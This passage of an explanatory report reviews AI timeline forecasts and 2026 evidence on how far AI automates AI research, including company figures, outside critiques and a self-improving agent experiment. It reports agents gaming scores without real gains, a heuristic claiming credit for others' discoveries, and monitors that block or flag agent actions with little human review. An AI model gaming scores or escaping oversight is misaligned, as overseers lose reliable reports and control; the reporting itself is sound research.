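| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

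The forecasters were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exact on the other two, so SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* did badly, was an unusual case. *AI 2027* came closer on RE-Bench, which is more relevant to AI research. It forecast a score of 1.3 by early 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

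Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would at most triple, so even from the correct figure they would have predicted no more than $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. This is possible because people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once, so a forecaster could be right about every benchmark in the table and still be wrong about how much research had sped up.

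### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner's forecasts from June 2024 had a similar record. A scorecard made two years later, using evidence Claude helped gather, lists three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

Spending on AI had grown even faster than he predicted. Models had reached roughly the level he expected on tests of office and professional work. Effective compute had grown at about the forecast rate of one order of magnitude a year. However, an audit in mid-2025 found that individual models could be half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, which is half a year of progress at that rate.

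Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about open models. He had expected them to fade as leading companies kept their best methods secret, which would give the United States a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, Chinese companies were releasing open models only about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, at much lower prices. A narrower version of his claim is defensible, since the best models were still proprietary, but his case for locking down research depended on rivals being unable to catch up. AI revenue was also behind his forecast. He had sketched an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

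The scorecard has no verdict yet on whether models could do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, or on an intelligence explosion. The successful forecasts therefore mostly concern inputs and test scores, not whether more effective compute will lead to an automated researcher.

### Why the dates moved in December 2025

The AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* on 30 December 2025. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating time horizons, with adjustments for AI's own help and for changes in the growth of chips and staff. It then tracks AI's research taste until AI matches the best human researcher. After that, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates or slows down.

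With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the arrival of *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the closest version of the old model. The forecasters divided the difference as follows.

| What changed | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI's help before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
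| Slower expected growth in chips and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computation, not only labour | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from observed time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than the old settings implied. Even that figure left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability. Most of the rest came from changes to the model or to its assumptions about the future.

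The largest change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, research gets harder as software improves, so a permanent doubling of effort raises growth only for a while before it falls back towards its earlier rate. AI has to keep increasing its contribution to keep progress above that rate. The forecasters also lowered the uplift they expected from AI systems partway to a superhuman coder. About half of that reduction came from fixing the bug in the old code, and the rest came from a more cautious method.

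The longer timelines are therefore weak evidence that AI progress slowed in 2025, because most of the problems were already in the model in April, and correcting them then would have given later dates. They are stronger evidence against the speed of the original scenario, because much of that speed came from assumptions the forecasters no longer accept.

They also became less confident about what happens once AI does all the research. The old model's median settings made each doubling of AI's uplift take about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. But the doublings still got faster in 38% of its simulations, and growth in computing power can speed up progress even when better taste alone can't.

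The new dates remain very sensitive to assumptions. One of the model's 33 parameters controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kokotajlo found that, with his other settings unchanged, steady doublings would delay it by five years, to 2034, but that it would arrive in 2030 if they kept to the recent pace of about four months each. The 0.6 years attributed to slower horizons is small compared with this range.

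The forecasters' overall judgements changed less than the model's results. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, and then to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, a change the AI Futures Project attributes to corrections to the model and to METR's slowdown result. By January 2026 it was 2035. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing 2027, the single most likely year in the old forecast, with the new medians. Some also mistook the results from Lifland's settings, which the model's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's view.

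Kokotajlo was uneasy about relying heavily on time horizons, and expected that METR might have to stop measuring them by 2027 because long tasks are expensive to build. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift from a careful study repeated every six months over several years, but nobody had collected that data.

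## What AI companies reported about their own research in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how AI contributes to their own research, though nobody had run the long, careful study of uplift that Kokotajlo wanted. Anthropic released figures in June and September, and OpenAI released some in September. Companies use their newest models before anyone else can, so these figures are the most direct evidence of what those models do for research. But outsiders can't reproduce them, the companies have a commercial interest in the results, and most of the figures measure how much work AI does rather than how fast AI is improving.

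### Code

Anthropic reported that it could trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. If anything, the 80% figure is too low. Anthropic says its tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software. However, engineers save no time if checking Claude's lines takes them as long as writing the lines themselves.

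The company also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in a baseline period. It describes that period inconsistently, as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so the two baselines differ only if the second includes 2025. Most of the rise came in 2026. According to Kwa (2026), a note on the figure by a METR researcher, output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

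Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Code has become easier to produce everywhere. GitHub, the platform where most of the world's software is developed, recorded about a billion code submissions in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the earlier rate. It is very unlikely that programmers were producing 14 times as much useful software.

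As evidence of quality, Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the user hadn't needed to correct anything. This method misses faults that nobody notices until later. In one of the sessions, Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was making a routine upgrade crash tens of thousands of training jobs. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is about as good now, but not all agree.

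The March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median estimate was fourfold, comes closer to measuring uplift. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the extra work they take on because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may have missed the subtleties of the question and METR had found that developers overestimate their own uplift. The poll also leaves out what happens to the output afterwards, such as waiting for review or for chips.

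### Experiments and judgement

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

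The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup on the same task is good evidence that Claude improved quickly at optimising something with a clear score, though most of the difficulty in research comes before anyone has a clear score. The size of the speedup also depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A company has usually already removed the worst waste from its real training code, so the result does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

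In April 2026 Anthropic ran a second experiment that left more to the AI. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings, closed 97%.

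The agents did this in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computation. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as much working time, and the comparison does not show that they were better per hour. That may not matter to a company, since the agents cost only about $22 an hour. A more serious limitation is that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and an improvement that works only in the experiment does not improve the next model. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

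Anthropic's third test measured how well models choose the next step in an investigation. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

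Anthropic acknowledges that the researcher's choices at these moments were easy to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision a researcher makes belonged to one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would have the better idea more than half the time only if over two thirds of those decisions were wrong turns. The test shows that the models' judgement is improving, but a laboratory that let Claude make all these decisions would probably have done worse. It could do better by asking Claude for a second opinion, if its researchers can recognise when a suggestion is an improvement.

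Anthropic responds to doubts about Claude's judgement by arguing that most progress in AI doesn't need much of it. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude does the rest. It is plausible that Claude could do the rest, but the argument also assumes that people could set directions for far more projects without choosing worse ones.

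### Anthropic's index of automation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed in September, when the company's chief executive was calling for a coordinated slowdown. The paper proposes that frontier companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

The 26% figure comes from the first measure. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude instance graded each kind on Epoch AI's scale. AI had led less than 1% of the work in February. By August it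 was at least a collaborator in more than 90%.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months partly reflects where the boundaries between the scale's grades fall. Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of task alone 85% of the time, and people keep intervening because of the other 15%. A modest gain in reliability could be enough for them to supervise less closely, and the whole category would then move up a grade. If many categories were just below the boundary, they could all cross it within a few months. The next boundary, beyond which no human is involved, may be much harder to cross, and none of Anthropic's work had crossed it.

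The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, while everything else went at its old pace, people would work only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, since people still have to supervise it. The sample comes from written records, which probably underrepresent the time people spend thinking. Claude did both the investigating and the grading, so any tendency to overrate AI's contribution would affect the whole index.

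Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and a monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these went to a person. Some of the time AI saves therefore comes from people not reviewing most of what it does. If Anthropic required more human review, part of the speed-up would disappear, even with the same model.

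Anthropic published a breakdown of how it used its computing power during one week in July. It warned that safety research usually needs less computation than training a frontier model, so safety's share of computing power is a poor measure of the effort the company puts into it.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median user in its research organisation used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but that by mid-August the median user was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 a day.

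In June, agents' total running time overtook the hours that people worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of agent time has no fixed equivalent in human time, because a slow agent that fails and starts again adds more to the total than one that succeeds on its first try. Even if agent and human hours were equally valuable, the agents would be like having about four times as many staff, rather than staff who work four times as fast.

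The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Experiments are a more direct measure of progress than lines of code, but the company's supply of chips grew a lot over that period, so researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI reports that the increase is associated with the use of its agents, but doesn't claim to have separated their effect from that of the additional chips.

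Changes in researchers' behavior are limited evidence that agents save them time, but better evidence than their beliefs about their own productivity. During 2026, OpenAI researchers posted less in a channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and the company found no sign that they had taken their questions to another human-run channel. One team also stopped holding sessions to help researchers with failing experiments.

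OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. A short plan can direct a month of work, so share of output is a poor measure of how much planning AI does, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on Epoch AI's work, but their figures can't be compared because Anthropic grades tasks by how independently AI does them, while OpenAI counts text by subject.

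Whether OpenAI met its intern target depends on how reliable an intern has to be, and OpenAI's definition set no success rate. Excluding cases with unclear outcomes, an AI classifier found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. GovAI notes that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The claim that the target was met is reasonable under OpenAI's definition, since human interns need help too, but it doesn't imply that a researcher can hand over several days of work and come back to a finished result.

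Other companies have published less. According to GovAI, Google reports that it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". GovAI calls company reporting incomplete and uneven. It would like to know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, because these quantities are inputs to growth models. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day gives partial information about spending on the last item, but it reflects customer prices, not the company's costs.

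### Whether more output means faster progress

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model, conducted before the poll of 130. METR concluded in a May review of the report that the survey showed little either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also found that people answer such questions badly, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

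METR also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can do all of it. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had used this survey to argue that AI was not yet doing too much, and the later poll suggested that AI was doing a great deal, but a small survey with vague questions is weak evidence for either claim.

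In a reply to the later poll, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated that a true fourfold labour speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. If he had believed the fourfold figure, he would have moved his median date for the Automated Coder from four years away to 1.3 years, mainly because it would mean that current AI was much more capable than he had thought. He considered a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

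Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the observed uplift is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the survey's fourfold figure. If the rest of Greenblatt's formula is right, for a 40-fold gain in labour to only double the pace, software progress would have to scale with labour to the power of about 0.25, which is below the range he finds plausible. With that exponent, a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.27 times as fast. Greenblatt suggests that the survey may mostly have captured a general impression, in which case neither 4 nor 40 corresponds to a definite speed-up.

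Observed progress can't easily settle the question. Over six months, a progress multiplier of 1.2 yields 7.2 months' worth of progress and a multiplier of 1.75 yields 10.5. The difference is large, but Anthropic's estimates of its recent acceleration varied by even more depending on where it placed the bend, and they covered acceleration from every cause, not only AI's help. The staff in March were also describing a model they had just begun to use, so most of its effect would appear in later models.

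Kwa estimated the speed-up from the amount of code researchers produce. He assumed that coding took up half of their time before AI and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of his model, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work, so a researcher who produces eight times as much code is √8, or 2.83, times as productive. This is what Greenblatt calls a labour speed-up.

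Kwa found that the answer depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of thinking and discussion. Kwa tested this by varying an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the one economists use for labour and computation.

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
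| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it as it gets easier. They would then merge eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller gain in speed would explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out, but this is partly luck, since it happens only when output has risen by a factor near 7.4. We could tell which row is closest to the truth from figures on how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time.

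The model depends much more on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. If AI speeds up routine code far more than code where mistakes are serious, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, although the uncertainty was wide. Correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to about 2x. People also write code they barely need. People at METR, for example, have rebuilt a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model also relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

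Kwa's central estimate after considering all this was an uplift of about 2.5x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought a twofold uplift was plausible but objected to inferring so much from one metric. Rush pointed out that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of only about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Kwa had already addressed the point about wordiness, arguing that it can explain little of the increase since late 2025 because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by then.

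Applying Greenblatt's formula to all these estimates gives the following.

| Basis | Researcher uplift | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff poll, taken literally | 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| Eightfold code, all equally valuable | 2.83x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Rush's figures in Kwa's simplest model | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |

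Every row is consistent with Anthropic's judgement in April that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, though the first row fits poorly with its statement that AI was "well short" of doing so. In August the company still put the speedup at less than twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

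Kwa was not much reassured by a multiplier below 2, because it counts only AI's contribution and companies are also adding chips. If Anthropic had eight times as much computing power in two years and researchers who were 3.5 times as productive, its research effort would be about five times as large as now, with AI accounting for only just a doubling. Some of the extra effort would be needed because research is getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have also found that extra output can create a backlog. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to that class of model in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if they were short of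 chips rather than people.

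## Outside tests and the case for slow progress, 2026

Most sceptics accept that AI now does a great deal of work at the companies that build it, but they doubt that the gains will compound. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes this case in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects language models to become central to AI development and thinks they may soon be able to stand in for most remote workers. But he expects that progress will, in retrospect, look more like a straight line than an exponential.

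Lambert says an intelligence explosion needs a closed loop in which models keep improving themselves, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all of this because automated research aims at targets that are too narrow, each extra agent adds less, and people still have to decide who gets the chips.

An explosion is possible even with some friction. In Burtsev's model, the outcome depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next AI model. Suppose each unit of improvement would produce 1.5 more units if nothing were lost. If 80% carries over, each unit produces 1.2 more and the gains still grow, but at 60% each unit produces only 0.9 and the gains fade. Lambert's conclusion therefore depends on the size of the losses, which he doesn't estimate. Burtsev does give one reason to expect them to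 grow, which is that human review and experiments may not keep up as the volume of research rises.

### Research without a score

Lambert's main objection is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. A model with a lower error isn't always more useful. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of the final training stages lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

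There is good evidence that automatic scores overstate AI's abilities. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. The researchers didn't want to rely on anonymous peer review because it is erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes.

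Their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, starts with a good paper that isn't public yet, so an agent can't have seen the findings in training and can't look them up. The paper's authors write down its central question without hinting at a promising approach and help choose a suitable budget. An agent then works on the question and writes its own paper, which the original authors grade as if it were a conference submission.

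Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether developers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other was about how to raise an alarm, before anyone knows the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had a computer with web access, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

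The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1. Both reviewers complained about poorly justified experiments, a lack of new ideas and nearly unreadable writing. For the alarm paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

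The agents did well at the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

The agents' problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The alarm agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never seriously looked for another. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Epoch AI reports a similar weakness in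 a complex board game, where models struggle to learn from experience.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no new contribution. This makes bad software a less likely explanation for the lack of new contributions. But both models come from the same generation, and the researchers couldn't test the stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Opus 4.8 also did better with extended reasoning than without it, so models may get better at this kind of work as their reasoning improves.

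Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance and the results were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes in each run are better evidence than the number of rejections. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

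A more important limitation is that the experiment tested only whether AI could do a whole project alone. Someone who checked on the personality agent after five hours could have told it to go back to its other hypotheses. The result is decent evidence that these models couldn't replace researchers, but it doesn't show how much faster they make researchers who supervise them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right that most of that development is scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents with these weaknesses could still do most of the work.

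### A closed loop that ran for eight days

A related objection, from a researcher named Yang in Der Spiegel (2026), is that people still choose which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. If a system can't tell whether its latest change was an improvement, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

This problem is easier to avoid when there is a reliable test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. In AIDE², an inner agent gets a program and a score, and keeps rewriting the program to raise the score until it has spent a fixed amount of money. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including how it searches for solutions and what it remembers.

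Each new version of the inner agent attempts the same set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of AI agents. AIDE² grades the solutions on data withheld from the inner agent. If the average grade is the best so far, the outer agent works from that version in the next round. The language models don't change between rounds. The inner agent runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7.

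The outer agent worked for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best grade. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other complete runs produced two and four improvements.

The final version keeps several strategies going instead of always refining its best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes mattered most, and one of the new rules never affected a decision.

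On four benchmarks not used for grading, including one in weather forecasting, the final version matched or beat the agent built by Weco's staff. It also cheated less on a separate set of tasks that involved writing faster code for chips. The share of cases in which the agent raised its score without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%. The staff-built agent did this in 39% of cases. When one of AIDE²'s scoring programs turned out to be faulty, the system repaired it instead of exploiting the fault. In EURISKO, by contrast, one heuristic got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

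This shows that an AI system can improve a research agent, but a recursive loop also requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements. The eight-day run couldn't test this, because the staff-built agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used the version from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the staff-built agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point.

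The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the staff-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the staff-built one took about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the results varied and more runs would have cost too much.

The number of steps may be a better comparison than the final grades, because the language models were fixed and both agents may have been approaching the most that better surrounding code could achieve. By that measure, the self-improved agent did slightly better. But three runs each are far too few to establish a difference, so nobody has yet shown that AIDE² gets better at improving itself.

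### More agents and the same few chips

Lambert also argues that a company may be able to run 10,000 AI workers but can't usefully direct them all at one problem. Similar models tend to produce similar ideas. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, let alone 300 or 400. Lambert expects AI managers to face the same limit.

Growth models already account for duplicated effort through the exponent λ. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make software progress 100 times as fast. If it is 0.3, progress is about 16 times as fast. Most of the extra labour is wasted in both cases, but the gain is still large. Lambert makes the stronger claim that the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments cap the gain.

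Nobody has settled whether such a ceiling exists. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a report on how far AI research can run in parallel, which it called a critical and overlooked factor in whether a technological singularity happens at all. Companies could avoid some duplication by making AI workers faster instead of more numerous, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

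AI could also do research by itself without displacing people. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, discusses an argument by the economist Tom Cunningham that autonomous AI researchers may have diminishing returns. A company would then spend money on agents first, and on people once the agents' returns had fallen. On this view, a rising share of automated work doesn't imply that people are about to become unnecessary. Many explosion models assume that people do become unnecessary. A fair criticism of those models is that the last part of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

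Lambert's last source of friction is company politics. People compete for computing power, and he doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems to run experiments from start to finish. He doesn't consider this a large obstacle by itself, and it would shrink if experiments chosen by AI did better than those chosen by people, since companies would then have a strong commercial reason to run more of them.

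### Looking for faster discovery

A large speed-up in research should eventually be visible to outsiders. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted later data. Three of the four measures had accelerated. This is evidence against linear progress, but the acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which people developed. Lambert expects a series of such advances, each of which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

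METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) measures discoveries instead of benchmark scores. In August, METR gathered public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone had credited AI, because it mainly wanted to know whether discovery as a whole had sped up.

| Series | Before 2026 | 2026 |
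|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers on arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
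| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year | no acceleration |
| Best bound on the cost of multiplying large matrices | last improved in 2024 | no acceleration |

The acceleration was sharpest in cybersecurity. Microsoft's vulnerability reports were coming in at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate and OpenSSL's at about 11 times. AI clearly played a large part in OpenSSL's increase, since METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws. The cause of Microsoft's increase is less certain because only 1.3% of its reports mentioned AI. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The number of flaws that attackers were known to be using also grew much more slowly, though attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

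Mathematics had probably sped up too, but the number of papers is weak evidence of this. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on arXiv, an online archive, didn't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more authors.

METR also checked several published lists of open problems. In 2026, AI helped to solve two of the problems and half of another. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved in three or more dimensions. The other results were on a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, of which just under two a year had previously been solved. Problems on the much longer list left by Paul Erdős were also being solved faster, but METR lacked reliable dates and couldn't explain an earlier increase in 2024.

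The results for algorithms are the most relevant to AI research and the best evidence for the sceptics. METR followed seven series, including competitions to train small AI models as fast as possible, and found no clear acceleration in any. AI contributed five improvements to one competition, the nanoGPT speedrun, but they made up a fairly small part of the total progress. In another, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which wasn't unusual by historical standards. METR found this surprising, because AI systems had recently set records on many individual optimisation problems.

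AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, but they do publish some examples. In May 2025, Google DeepMind said that its system AlphaEvolve had made one part of the Gemini model's code 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The example supports both sides, because AI had made a real improvement that outsiders wouldn't otherwise have known about, but a large speed-up in one part of the code had only a small effect on total training time.

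METR's data can't show why the fields differ. People may have spent more on AI searches for software flaws, or such searches may suit AI better. Some of the algorithm records also change too rarely to show a recent speed-up. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, has one major release a year, and the record for a well-known text-compression prize hasn't changed since October 2023.

### Mathematics as evidence of research ability

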